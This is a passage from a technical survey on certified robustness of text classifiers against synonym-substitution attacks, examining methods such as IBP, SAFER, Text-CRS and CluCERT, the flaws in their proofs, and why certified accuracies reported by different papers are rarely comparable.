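Because mixtures also differ from real substitutions, Dong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the weights towards a single word. Under PWWS, an attack that replaces the most influential words first, the penalty raised the IMDB CNN's accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7%. In the main comparison, the CNN's accuracy under the genetic attack was 78.2% with ASCC training and 75.0% with IBP training, while the LSTM's was 79.0% with ASCC and 64.7% with IBP. These accuracies under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and only the IBP networks also have a lower bound.

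Much of the robustness seems to come from the word vectors. When Dong and colleagues put the vectors from ASCC into an LSTM and trained the rest of the model normally, its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with GloVe vectors.

The linear bounds of Xu and colleagues provide certificates and avoid the empty corner of the box at the input. ReLU is not linear, but over a known interval it lies between two straight lines. For z from −1 to 1, for instance, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. The method replaces each nonlinear function in the network with a pair of lines and works back from the margin to the input. This leaves a constant b and one linear term per word, which the dynamic programme for budgets takes as input. The programme evaluates each term at the vectors of real words, so this last step uses only the list S(x,i).

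Bouri and colleagues use the set in yet another way. They compute a number Mⱼ that limits how steeply an output F can change along input coordinate j, and a number Tⱼₖ that limits how fast that slope itself can change. If δ is the difference between the vectors of the altered text and the original, then

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

The method uses the synonym lists only to compute δ. The training penalty is the sum of all the M and T values, so training needs no list, which suits a defender who does not know the attacker's synonyms.

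The second sum, however, does not improve the certificate. M limits the slope everywhere in the input region, so the first sum already bounds the change, and adding a positive amount only loosens that bound. The second sum would be useful if the first used the slopes at x, which can be much smaller than their maximum. Penalising T may still make a network more stable in practice, but the formula gives no reason to expect stronger certificates than those from Bouri and Saoud's method, which limits only the slopes.

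### Sampling from a larger pool

Randomized smoothing does not use word vectors in its proof, so it works with any classifier, including BERT. SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, needs two lists for every word w:

- the synonym set S(w), which contains the words an attacker may use
- the sampling pool P(w), from which the method draws random substitutes

To make each random variant for the vote, the method replaces every word in the text with a random word from its pool.

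S(w) contains every word whose cosine similarity to w is at least 0.8 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors, after a further step that removes directions shared by most of the vocabulary. There is no cap on the number of words. To build P(w), Ye and colleagues:

1. Link every pair of synonyms.
2. Collect all words that a chain of links connects to w, including w itself. Call this group B(w).
3. If B(w) has at least K words, take the K most similar to w as P(w).
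4. If B(w) has fewer than K words, take the whole group.

Every word in S(w) should keep the meaning of w, because the certificate requires the label to stay the same after the swap. The words in P(w) only need to leave enough information for the classifier to predict the correct label. With K = 100, a word in a large group stays unchanged in only 1% of the random variants, and many of its replacements will be poor synonyms. The classifier can handle these variants because it is trained on the same kind.

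#### The certificate

The certificate depends on the overlap of w, the smallest share of its pool that remains when a synonym w′ takes its place:

q(w) = min { |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)| : w′ ∈ S(w) }

Without a budget, the limit on how far the vote can shift takes in every word of the text:

q_X = 1 − q(x₁) q(x₂) … q(x_L)

The correct label may lose this share while another gains it, so the correct label's lead must be greater than 2q_X.

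Suppose that in "The acting was truly good" the overlaps are 0.95 for "acting", 0.9 for "good" and 1 for "truly". The other two words have no synonyms, so their overlap is also 1. Then q_X = 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.145, so at most 14.5% of the random variants of the original text are not also variants of the altered text. In the worst case, the classifier assigns the correct label to all of those variants and the wrong label to all the variants that replace them. The correct label's lead must therefore exceed 2 × 0.145 = 0.29, which with two labels means more than 64.5% of the votes.

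The method estimates the votes from a sample, so it also needs a safety margin. With n random variants, C labels and a significance level of α, the measured lead must exceed 2q_X by a further

2 √( (ln(1/α) + ln C) / 2n )

Ye and colleagues use 5,000 variants and a level of 1%. For two labels the extra margin is 0.046, so the example needs a measured lead above 0.336. They also prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone, because for any text there could be a classifier with the same shares that shift by the full amount under attack.

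#### What the certificate demands of the lists

The proof requires P(w) and P(w′) to be the same size whenever w and w′ are synonyms. Suppose P(w) contains the words a and b, while P(w′) contains a, b, c and d. Everything in P(w) is also in P(w′), so the formula gives an overlap of 1, which implies no change in the vote. But after w is swapped for w′, half of the draws are c or d, which could not be drawn before. The linked-word construction avoids this error because two synonyms always belong to the same group, so their pools both contain either K words or as many words as the group.

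Ye and colleagues also assume that synonymy is symmetric. Lists of the eight nearest neighbours are not symmetric, so a builder who uses them should treat each link as running both ways when forming groups. Otherwise a word and its substitute might have different groups and pools of different sizes.

A language-model filter can shorten the attacker's lists without invalidating the proof, because the overlap is a minimum over the attacker's words, and removing words can only raise that minimum or leave it unchanged. The pools, however, must not depend on the sentence. Otherwise, replacing one word could change the pools of its neighbours, which the formula does not account for.

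Swapping words within a linked group of fewer than K members does not weaken the guarantee. Suppose "truly", "really", "genuinely" and "actually" form a group of four with no links to other words. At K = 100, all four have the same pool, so the overlap between their pools is 1. The smoothed classifier draws from the same four words whichever of them the text contains, so its prediction stays the same. For such groups, the method gives the same guarantee as using one representation for all linked words.

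In larger groups, two synonyms can have different pools. Sixty-nine such words are enough to rule out a certificate, even with an overlap of 0.99 for each.

To cover attacks with words outside the list, Ye and colleagues suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set. This is hard to do with their own construction, because the token would link the whole vocabulary into a single group and no word would be free any more.

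#### The size of the pool

Ye and colleagues tested different values of K with a CNN on 1,250 IMDB reviews:

| K | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.9 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.9 |
| 1000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.4 |

A larger pool makes the overlaps bigger and brings more groups below the size limit, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy shrinks. It also blurs more distinctions between words. At K = 1000, the pool for "good" may well include words of the opposite sentiment, and clean accuracy drops by 20 points. Certified accuracy is highest at K = 100, although the difference from K = 250 is within the margin of error.

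Unlike the distance threshold ρ, K is safe to tune for certified accuracy on development data. Changing K doesn't make the test easier, because the attacker's set S(w) stays the same, so a higher score reflects a better classifier.

With K = 100 and the same synonym sets, BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Ordinary BERT, without smoothing, had 91% clean accuracy and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

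### Distances measured in synonym ranks

SAFER draws every word in a pool with equal probability. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, argue that a close synonym should be more likely than a distant one. They sort the synonyms of each word by cosine similarity and number them, with 0 for the word itself, 1 for its closest synonym and so on. The probability of drawing a synonym falls by a constant factor with each rank:

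probability of rank a ∝ exp(−εa), with ε = 5/s

where s is the number of synonyms in the list. The last of them is thus about 148 times less likely than the original word. The experiments use lists of 50, 100 and 250.

The ranks also define the size of an attack, which is the sum of the ranks of all the substitutes. If the correct label has a share of at least p of the votes and every other label has at most r, the certified radius is the larger of

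(1/2ε) ln(p/r) and −(1/ε) ln(1 − p + r)

With s = 250, p = 0.99 and r = 0.01, the second expression is larger and gives about 196. Zhang, Hong and colleagues explain that with a radius of 200, every word in a 50-word text may change to any of its four closest synonyms. Within the same radius, an attacker could instead replace four words, each with its 50th-closest synonym.

This radius limits the sum of the substitutes' ranks, not the number of changed words. If the substitutes in the worked example are ranked in the order of the neighbour lists, a radius of 3 covers replacing only "truly" with its third synonym, "actually". It also covers replacing "acting", "truly" and "good" all at once with their closest synonyms. To cover all 24 filtered sentences, the radius has to be at least 6, the sum of the highest allowed ranks at the three positions (1 + 3 + 2). A radius of 6 also covers sentences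 with "interim", which has rank 2 and is removed by the language-model filter, so the proof cannot benefit from the filter.

Sampling limits the radius of such certificates. With the 100,000 variants and 99.9% confidence that Zhang, Hong and colleagues use, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most about 444 for s = 250 and 89 for s = 50. If each changeable word has eight substitutes, a certificate without a budget could cover at most 55 such words for s = 250 and 11 for s = 50.

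For BERT on IMDB, Zhang, Hong and colleagues report certified accuracies of 89.6%, 83.6% and 78.8% for lists of 50, 100 and 250, without stating a radius. Their procedure returns a radius whenever the winning label has a proven majority, so a text seems to count as certified even if its radius is below 1, which allows no substitutions. Their curves of certified accuracy at each radius are more informative.

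The proof also has a gap that matters for anyone who builds the lists. It treats an attack on "good" as a shift along the synonym list for "good". If the attacker writes "excellent", the proof assumes that the method still draws from the list for "good", with "excellent" as the most likely choice. But the method receives only the altered text, so it draws from the list for "excellent", which may contain different words in a different order. SAFER accounts for this change with the overlap q(w). The radius would be valid if all the words in a group shared one fixed ordering, but similarity lists don't generally have this property.

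### Synonyms in the samples but not in the guarantee

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, applies smoothing to large language models that are available only through an online service. It uses synonyms to produce random variants, but its guarantee has no synonym set. The steps are:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The method masks random positions in this shortened text and fills each one with a synonym from WordNet, an embedding or a specialist word list.
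3. It discards variants whose meaning appears too far from the original, groups the rest by similarity, and keeps only the largest cluster.
4. The language model labels the variants in that cluster, and the method calculates a certified radius from the votes.

A radius of d is meant to guarantee the label for any text that differs from the shortened text in at most d words, whatever those words are. This is the wrong guarantee for sentiment, even though it looks stronger than one over synonyms. A radius of 1 for "The acting was truly good" would also require the label "positive" for "The acting was truly bad".

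The guarantee also applies only to the shortened text. An attacker who swaps one word of the full review may also change the importance ranking, and the method may then keep different words. The shortened texts from before and after that swap could therefore differ in more than d places.

#### The factor gamma

Let n be the length of the shortened text and s the number of words that stay unmasked in each variant. The probability that at least one of d changed words stays unmasked is

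Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions out of n. With ten words, three of them unmasked, Δ is 0.3 for one change and 0.53 for two. *CluCERT* requires a lead greater than 2γΔ, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how often the label changes when a changed word stays visible.

The proof defines γ as the worst case over all pairs of texts and all choices of masked positions. It also assumes that the same positions always produce the same variant, so for any one pair and choice of positions, the label either changes or it doesn't. γ is therefore 1 unless changing up to d words never affects the label. In practice, the method sets γ to roughly the share of votes for the correct label, which assumes that this share does not depend on which words stay visible.

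That assumption fails for the words an attacker would choose. Suppose a shortened review has ten words and each variant leaves three unmasked, so "awful" is visible in 30% of the variants. The model is always right when the word is visible and right in 65% of the other variants, so its share of correct votes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.755. With γ = 0.755, the method allows for a loss of 0.755 × 0.3 ≈ 0.227, which leaves 0.528, and it certifies the review against one change. But if the attacker replaces "awful" with a word that makes the model wrong whenever it is visible, the correct share falls to 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 and the label flips. With γ = 1, the method would not have certified the review.

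The estimate has another weakness when there are more than two labels, because it limits only how far votes for the correct label can fall, while votes for another label may rise by as much as Δ.

Another problem is that CluCERT fills a masked position with a synonym of the word that was there. A masked "good" may become "decent" and a masked "awful" may become "dreadful", so the variants still depend on the original word. According to the proof, the original and altered texts produce identical variants whenever all the changed words are masked. This would be true if the mask stayed in place, as in the earlier method RanMASK, or if the replacement depended only on the visible words. Setting γ = 1 does not repair this step of the proof.

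#### Whether clustering preserves the guarantee

Clustering is supposed to remove variants that have lost the original meaning. *CluCERT* proves that the radius grows if clustering raises the correct label's share of votes and lowers the other labels' shares, but it assumes this shift without showing that it occurs. A more serious problem is that the bound applies to votes over all the variants, while the method counts votes only in the largest cluster.

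A small change in the text can change which cluster is largest. Suppose 520 of 1,000 variants form one cluster, which the model labels positive, and the other 480 form a second, which it labels negative. Clustering turns this narrow majority into a unanimous positive vote. If a substitution moves 21 variants from the first cluster to the second, the second becomes the largest, and the vote becomes almost unanimously negative. The proof does not limit this effect, so clustering does not preserve the guarantee.

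The reported average radii are 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on the news collection AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Without clustering they are only slightly smaller, at 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. Besides leaving out clustering, a valid certificate would need γ = 1, fixed mask tokens instead of synonyms, and a vote over all the variants. It would then hold for arbitrary changes to the shortened text, but it would no longer use the synonym lists.

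## Comparing the threat models of different papers

Results tables often list certified accuracies from several papers side by side, even though the tests behind them differ in almost every respect. In the table below, "unstated" marks a detail that a paper leaves out, and a dash marks a cell with nothing to enter.

| Work | Candidates | k | Limit | Language-model filter | Budget | Open to change | Data | Number reported |
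|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues, 2018 | Counter-fitted GloVe | 8 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | Best 4 by rank | 20% (IMDB), 25% (SNLI) | All but common articles and prepositions; only the hypothesis in SNLI | IMDB, SNLI | Attack success on correctly labelled texts |
| Jia and colleagues, 2019 | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 | Unstated | Drop of at most 5 nats, in testing only | None | Whole review; only the hypothesis in SNLI | IMDB, SNLI | Certified accuracy, accuracy under attack |
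| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | Synonyms, at most 48 single swaps per sentence | – | – | None | 1 to 6 words | Whole sentence | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Certified, exact and under attack |
| Ye and colleagues, 2020 | Counter-fitted GloVe, further processed | No cap | Cosine 0.8 | None | None | Whole text | IMDB, Amazon | Certified accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | Code of Jia and colleagues | 8 | As in that code | As in that code | 1 to 6 words | First 32 tokens | SST-2 | Certified accuracy |
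| RanMASK, 2021 | Any word | – | – | None | Number of words | Shortened text | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K | Average certified radius |
| *Text-CRS*, 2023 | Synonyms ranked by cosine | 50, 100 or 250 | – | None | Sum of synonym ranks | Whole text | IMDB | Certified accuracy, radius unstated |
| Bouri and Saoud, 2025 | GloVe; the attacks use other sources | 8 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | None | None | Whole text | IMDB, Yahoo! Answers | Accuracy under attack |
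| *CluCERT*, 2025 | Any word; synonyms only in the samples | Unstated | Unstated | Sentence similarity, threshold unstated | Number of words | Shortened text | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K | Certified accuracy, average certified radius |
| Bouri and colleagues, 2026 | GloVe; the attacks use other sources | 8 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | None | None | Whole text | IMDB, Yahoo! Answers | Accuracy under attack, correctly labelled texts only |

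The row for RanMASK, a smoothing method that hides random words behind a mask, describes the version that *CluCERT* uses as a baseline.

Two papers that use the same dataset may limit its texts to different lengths. Alzantot and colleagues cut IMDB reviews to 100 words, while Bouri and Saoud allow a length of 512. A shorter text has fewer positions to attack but gives the classifier less evidence.

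The last column mixes several metrics, some of which are easy to convert. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM with 90% clean accuracy and succeeded on 97% of the reviews the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy under attack on all reviews was about 0.90 × 0.03 = 2.7%. Jia and colleagues report 6.9% for their ordinarily trained LSTM. Both figures now measure accuracy under attack, but the two attacks chose from different sets of substitute words.

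### When two certified accuracies are comparable

If two classifiers are certified on the same test texts over the same perturbation set, the one with the higher certified accuracy is proven to classify more of the texts correctly under every perturbation in the set. It isn't necessarily more robust, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Comparing robustness itself takes one number of each kind. Let a₂ be the accuracy of f₂ under an attack that stays inside the shared set B. If c₁ is greater than a₂, then

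RA(f₁, B) ≥ c₁ > a₂ ≥ RA(f₂, B)

and f₁ is more robust than f₂ on those texts. The IMDB results of Jia and colleagues pass this stricter test. Their robustly trained CNN has a certified accuracy of 74.2%, and the bag-of-words network gets 70.5% under attack, so the CNN is more robust on the 1,000 reviews. On SNLI the order remains open. The bag-of-words network has the higher certified accuracy, at 72.7%, but the attention network gets 73.7% under attack.

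Nested sets allow a comparison in one direction. If every text in B₁ is also in B₂, a proof over B₂ also covers B₁. So if c₂ is at least as high as c₁, f₂ has at least as good a guarantee on B₁ as f₁ does. If c₂ is lower, the results don't show which classifier has the better guarantee on B₁, because c₂ was measured over a larger set.

If two papers' sets of allowed texts overlap but neither contains the other, both proofs hold for the texts in the overlap. Readers still can't use the reported numbers to rank the classifiers, because either method might certify more inputs if it only had to cover the overlap.

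Sometimes the settings alone show that one substitution set contains another. If both sets use the same vectors and language model, one contains the other when its k, distance limit, log-likelihood threshold and budget are all at least as loose. A single stricter setting can break this containment. For example, one list might hold a word's eight nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.75, and a second might hold all words with a cosine of at least 0.8. If a word has twelve neighbours above 0.8, four of them appear only in the second list, while a word whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.77 has a substitute only in the first.

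Filters that rank candidates are harder to compare. Alzantot and colleagues keep the four candidates that fit the context best. Raising k from 8 to 12 adds candidates, which may displace words that were in the top four. A larger k can therefore produce a set that doesn't contain the original one.

The safest method is to compare the finished substitution lists, position by position, on the same texts. Both papers must also split the texts into words in the same way and count misclassified texts as failures. Small differences may still be due to sampling error, since a certified accuracy of about 75% on 1,000 texts has a 95% margin of nearly 3 percentage points either way.

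### Which results pass the test

The next table applies these conditions to the pairs that look most comparable.

| Results | Texts | Perturbation sets | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues; Ye and colleagues | Different samples of IMDB | Not known to be nested | No |
| Jia and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Different data | Same construction, with a budget added | No |
| Huang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Same source of sentences | Not known to be nested | No |
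| Ye and colleagues; *Text-CRS* | IMDB | Different lists, one radius unstated | No |
| Xu and colleagues; RanMASK | SST-2, shortened for RanMASK | Nested if both use full sentences | Only after a rerun, in one direction |
| *CluCERT*; RanMASK | Same | Same | No, because one proof fails |
| Ye and colleagues; their reruns of earlier methods | Same | Same | Yes |

No two certified accuracies from different papers are directly comparable. The only comparable pair comes from a single paper that reran the older methods on its own synonym sets.

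Jia et al. and Ye et al. have the most comparable threat models, since both certify a CNN on IMDB with no budget. If they had used the same vectors, whether Ye et al.'s substitution sets contained Jia et al.'s would depend on Jia et al.'s distance limit, which their paper doesn't state. If the limit was a Euclidean distance of 0.5, every substitute would have a cosine of at least 0.875 and would also pass Ye et al.'s limit of 0.8. Jia et al.'s cap of eight words and language-model filter could only remove substitutes, so their sets would still be inside Ye et al.'s. But if 0.5 was a limit on the squared distance, the cosine could be as low as 0.75, and neither paper's sets need contain the other's. The vectors also differ, because Ye et al. process theirs with "all-but-the-top", which changes the cosines, so only comparing the lists themselves could show whether one paper's sets contain the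 other's.

A low certified result over a large substitution set is weak evidence that a method is poor. RanMASK's guarantee allows any word as a replacement, so for the same number of changed words it covers every synonym swap and many other changes. *CluCERT* reports an average certified radius of 1.24 words for RanMASK on SST-2. With that average, at most 1.24/6, or about 21%, of the texts can have a radius of six or more. Xu and colleagues certify over 70% of sentences against six synonym swaps. This gap doesn't show that RanMASK is the weaker method, because its guarantee has to hold for far more replacements.

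*CluCERT* and RanMASK do share a threat model in the comparison, including the step that shortens the text. The average radius on SST-2 rises from 1.24 to 1.58, but the 1.58 relies on the faulty proof described in the previous section, so it isn't a valid lower bound.

The reruns by Ye and colleagues give the following certified accuracies, in percent, all for CNNs:

| Method | IMDB (1,250 reviews) | Amazon (6,500 reviews) |
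|---|---|---|
| IBP of Jia and colleagues | 79.74 | 14.00 |
| IBP of Huang and colleagues | 78.74 | 12.36 |
| Smoothing of Ye and colleagues | 81.16 | 24.92 |

On Amazon, where the classifier chooses among five labels, the advantage of smoothing is far too large to be chance. On IMDB the advantage is 1.4 points, which could easily be chance with 1,250 reviews. The paper's best IMDB result, 87.35%, comes from BERT. Part of that gain must come from the stronger network, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the certification method alone.

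The 78.74% in the middle row may describe something closer to ordinary IBP, because Ye and colleagues don't explain how they adapted Huang and colleagues' method. Huang and colleagues designed their simplex for a few substitutions, and it grows in proportion to the number allowed. With no limit on substitutions, every corner would lie hundreds of times too far from a typical review.

### One method with two scores

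IBP training with a CNN has a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB in the paper by Jia and colleagues and 79.74% in the rerun by Ye and colleagues. A new method with 77% would beat one of these figures and lose to the other. At least six things changed between the two tests:

| Setting | Original: 74.2% | Rerun: 79.74% |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the synonyms | Counter-fitted Paragram | Counter-fitted GloVe with "all-but-the-top" |
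| Neighbours per word | At most 8 | No cap |
| Similarity limit | Unstated | Cosine of at least 0.8 |
| Language-model filter | Drop of at most 5 nats | None |
| Test reviews | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Training length | Until certified accuracy on development data stopped improving | 60 epochs |

The rerun may also have kept words outside the synonym vocabulary, which could raise the score. Jia and colleagues delete these words, but Ye and colleagues don't mention the step.

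Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The scores differ by 5.5 points, and the 95% margin for the difference between independent samples of these sizes is about 3.5 points.

Two of the changes, removing the cap and removing the language-model filter, should have lowered the score. The filter alone seems to add about 6 points to the original network's score. Something else must have more than offset this, such as different vectors, a stricter similarity limit or better training. Training could account for part of the offset. Jia and colleagues normally increase the weight of the worst-case loss gradually. When they kept it constant instead, the CNN's certified accuracy on development data rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

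Readers can't tell from the published numbers how much each of these causes contributes, because the networks, the synonym sets and the reviews all changed together. Separating them would take little compute, since IBP certifies 1,000 reviews in seconds. Certifying one trained network on the same reviews with both sets would isolate the effect of the sets. Training a second network on the other set and repeating the test would show how much the training contributes.

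Neither published IBP score is a safe baseline. Anyone who proposes a new method should rerun IBP on the new substitution sets, as Ye and colleagues did, and publish the sets.

### Certified robustness measured by attack

GBM (Bouri and Saoud) and S-GBT (Bouri and colleagues) come with formulas that could in principle certify a text. But what both papers report as certified robust accuracy is accuracy under attack, and neither paper reports how many texts its formula certifies.

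The papers' calculation for the recurrent network, a BiLSTM, wouldn't be enough for such a count anyway. Both papers compute limits only for the last cell in each reading direction, which processes the final word. Those limits cover changes to that word and to the state that arrives from earlier steps. Certifying a review in which the fifth word changes would also require a limit on how the change grows through every step in between. The CNN's limits cover all the words, but only as far as the pooling layer, so a certificate would still need to account for the final layer.

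#### Different denominators

On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions with ten topic labels, the S-GBT CNN has 63.3% clean accuracy but 90.7% accuracy under attack, because Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the model classifies correctly. Measured on all texts, its accuracy under attack is about 0.633 × 90.7% = 57.4%.

GBM's figures appear to include misclassified texts. Bouri and Saoud say they randomly sampled 1,000 test texts and don't mention removing the misclassified ones. Their results for IBP support this reading. They report 81.7% clean accuracy on IMDB for the IBP-trained CNN and 76.0% under the genetic attack, close to the 81% and 75.0% that Jia and colleagues report for all reviews. If only correctly classified reviews counted, accuracy under attack should be above 90%.

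The S-GBT paper repeats the earlier paper's figures for GBM and every other defence unchanged, so its results table appears to mix accuracies calculated with two different denominators. The next table uses the same denominator for all of them. Each cell lists the accuracies under attacks with words from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet, in that order. The "all texts" column gives S-GBT's reported figures multiplied by its clean accuracy.

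| Data and network | S-GBT, clean | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, all texts | GBM, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 79.4 | 80.3 / 83.0 / 92.3 | 63.8 / 65.9 / 73.3 | 76.3 / 76.6 / 84.3 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 88.4 | 86.1 / 85.6 / 92.4 | 76.1 / 75.7 / 81.7 | 76.8 / 77.8 / 84.3 |
| Yahoo!, CNN | 63.3 | 88.6 / 89.0 / 90.7 | 56.1 / 56.3 / 57.4 | 66.2 / 66.1 / 67.3 |
| Yahoo!, BiLSTM | 66.4 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 89.8 | 58.4 / 58.1 / 59.6 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 68.6 |

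On all texts, S-GBT scores below GBM in all twelve comparisons, though some of the IMDB differences for the BiLSTM are within the margin of error. The headline gain of 23.4 points on Yahoo! Answers (90.7 minus 67.3) becomes a loss of about 10 points when both figures use the same denominator.

This conclusion depends on GBM's figures covering all texts. If they also leave out misclassified texts, converting both methods' figures puts S-GBT ahead in nine of the twelve cases. The evidence from IBP makes that omission unlikely, but the first paper doesn't specify which texts the figures cover.

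Both papers also take their headline figures from the HowNet attack, which lowered accuracy the least. If an attacker may use any of the three sources, the lowest accuracy is the relevant upper bound. For GBM's BiLSTM on IMDB, that is 76.8%, rather than the 84.3% measured under the HowNet attack.

GBM still looks useful as a defence without a guarantee. On IMDB, a CNN trained with GBM has 90.2% clean accuracy, slightly above the 89.7% from ordinary training, and the attacks change far fewer of its predictions. Training a BiLSTM takes 25 seconds per epoch with GBM and almost five minutes with IBP. But the benefit varies with the network. On S4, a newer kind of network for long sequences, GBM reaches only 49.4% accuracy under the WordNet attack and 42.6% under the HowNet attack.

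#### Neighbours in GloVe space

Both papers describe their substitution set as the eight nearest words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 "in the GloVe embedding space", and say they follow Jia and colleagues. But Jia and colleagues took neighbours from counter-fitted vectors. Taken literally, the GloVe rule would bring back the antonyms that counter-fitting removes. A distance of 0.5 would also mean something different, because GloVe vectors, unlike the counter-fitted ones, don't generally have length 1.

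This may be a slip in the description. It has little effect on the reported results, because the training penalties and two of the three attacks don't use these lists. Neither paper says whether it applied the limits of eight words and 0.5 to the attacks. Anyone certifying these networks over the stated set would have to guess which vectors to use.

### Attacks from software libraries

Researchers often run attacks from a library, whose settings may differ from those in the paper the attack is named after. TextAttack's version of the attack by Jia and colleagues adds two restrictions to the original: it changes at most 20% of the words, and it never changes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "so"). Alzantot and colleagues also used a 20% limit for IMDB, but they used 25% for SNLI, while TextAttack's version applies 20% to every dataset.

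These restrictions would rule out some of the published attack examples. For instance, the original attack on the review with "count how times" made 16 changes, including one to the stop word "so", but a 20% limit allows only 13.

Accuracy under a capped attack can still be compared with a certificate for unlimited changes. As long as the capped attack stays within the original substitution set, the accuracy under attack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound is looser, so the network looks more robust than it would against the original attack. Words from outside the set are a bigger problem, and the library's handling of the language-model filter, described earlier, can let them in.

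The attacks also differ in how long they search. Alzantot and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, while Jia and colleagues and the library allow 40. A longer search can find more failures even with the same substitution set and the same population of altered texts, so "genetic attack" can refer to tests of different strength.

Figures can seem to contradict each other when the attack doesn't match the certificate. Ye and colleagues certify 87.35% of IMDB reviews for their smoothed BERT, and conclude that its accuracy under attack must be at least as high. Bouri and Saoud report 9.5% accuracy for the same defence under TextFooler, below the 10.3% for undefended BERT.

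Both figures can be right because TextFooler's usual cosine limit of 0.5 allows many words that the certificate, with its limit of 0.8, doesn't cover. Bouri and Saoud also don't say whether the attack targeted the vote over random variants or the single underlying network, which has no guarantee.

Attack results can vary substantially between papers, even for undefended BERT. Ye and colleagues report 20.1% under TextFooler on IMDB, almost twice the figure that Bouri and Saoud list. The papers used different samples and may have used different attack settings.

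### What a paper must state

The simplest way to make a set reproducible is to publish the finished lists S(x,i) for every test text. Jia and colleagues come close to this with their released neighbour lists and language-model scores. Finished lists still don't explain how to treat a new text, so a paper should also state:

- **Vectors:** the exact file, any further processing, and whether the vectors have length 1.
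- **Neighbour rule:** k, the limit, and whether the limit applies to the distance, the squared distance or the cosine.
- **Exclusions:** the treatment of stop words, inflected forms, capital letters and unknown words, and whether each step comes before or after the cut to k words.
- **Language model:** the model and its version, the window, the threshold and the base of the logarithm, whether the other words in the window are the original ones, and whether the filter also applies in training.
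- **Budget:** a count or a share of the words, the rounding rule, and whether punctuation counts.
- **Input:** the software that splits the text into words, the maximum length, and the parts that may change.
- **Test texts:** their identifiers, and whether the score includes misclassified texts.
- **Score:** a proof or an attack, with the significance level for a smoothed classifier, or the number of search rounds and the source of words for an attack.

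Publishing a few summary figures, such as the median number of changeable words per text and the median size of the perturbation set, also helps others check that they have rebuilt the sets correctly. For example, the IMDB sets of Jia and colleagues have a median of about 10³¹ altered versions per text and a maximum of about 10²⁷¹. If the rebuilt sets give very different figures, at least one setting must be wrong.

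## Whether the substitutes keep the meaning and the label

A substitution set may have two kinds of error even if others can rebuild it exactly. It may include a substitute that changes the text's correct label, so that certification requires the classifier to label the new text incorrectly. It may also omit a real synonym, and the certificate then doesn't cover attacks that use that word.

### How the errors appear in the numbers

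Suppose that a share b of the test texts have at least one altered version with a different correct label. A classifier that always agreed with human readers would count as a failure on all of these texts, so its robust accuracy could be no higher than 1 − b. If some other classifier has a certified accuracy c above that limit, then for at least

c + b − 1

of the texts, the certificate proves that the classifier mislabels an altered version. For example, if b were 40% on IMDB, at least 14.2% of reviews would have such a certificate from the CNN that Jia and colleagues certify at 74.2%. These proofs count as successes, so the score gives no warning of them. Training on bad substitutes can also lower clean accuracy.

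An attack that may use words outside the list can expose missing synonyms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, trained a CNN on SST-2 with IBP and the neighbour lists of Jia and colleagues. The genetic attack, which uses the same kind of list, succeeded on 23.0% of sentences, while BAE, which takes its words from a masked language model, succeeded on 64.4%. The figures were 62.0% and 71.0% against an ordinarily trained CNN, so robust training stopped most of the attacks that used listed words but few of the others.

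Missing synonyms don't account for all of that gap. In one of BAE's successful attacks, a film that "resembles a bad high school production" became one that "resembles a great high school production". A classifier should change its label here because the sentiment has changed. People have to read the examples to separate such cases from real failures.

### Human judgements of the label

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers whether each of 100 film reviews altered by their attack was positive or negative, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. Jia and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the substitutions keep the label. But the attack changed at most 20% of the words in those reviews, and the sets of Jia and colleagues don't limit how many words can change, so the result does not apply to them.

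A much larger study has a comparison with unaltered texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine attacks. Each person labelled five altered and five unaltered texts, never two versions of the same one. Other questions showed the original and altered texts together and asked whether the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The averages for five of the attacks were:

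| Texts | Source of substitutes | Correct label (%) | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 88.8 | – |
| Genetic attack, later version | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 1.70 |

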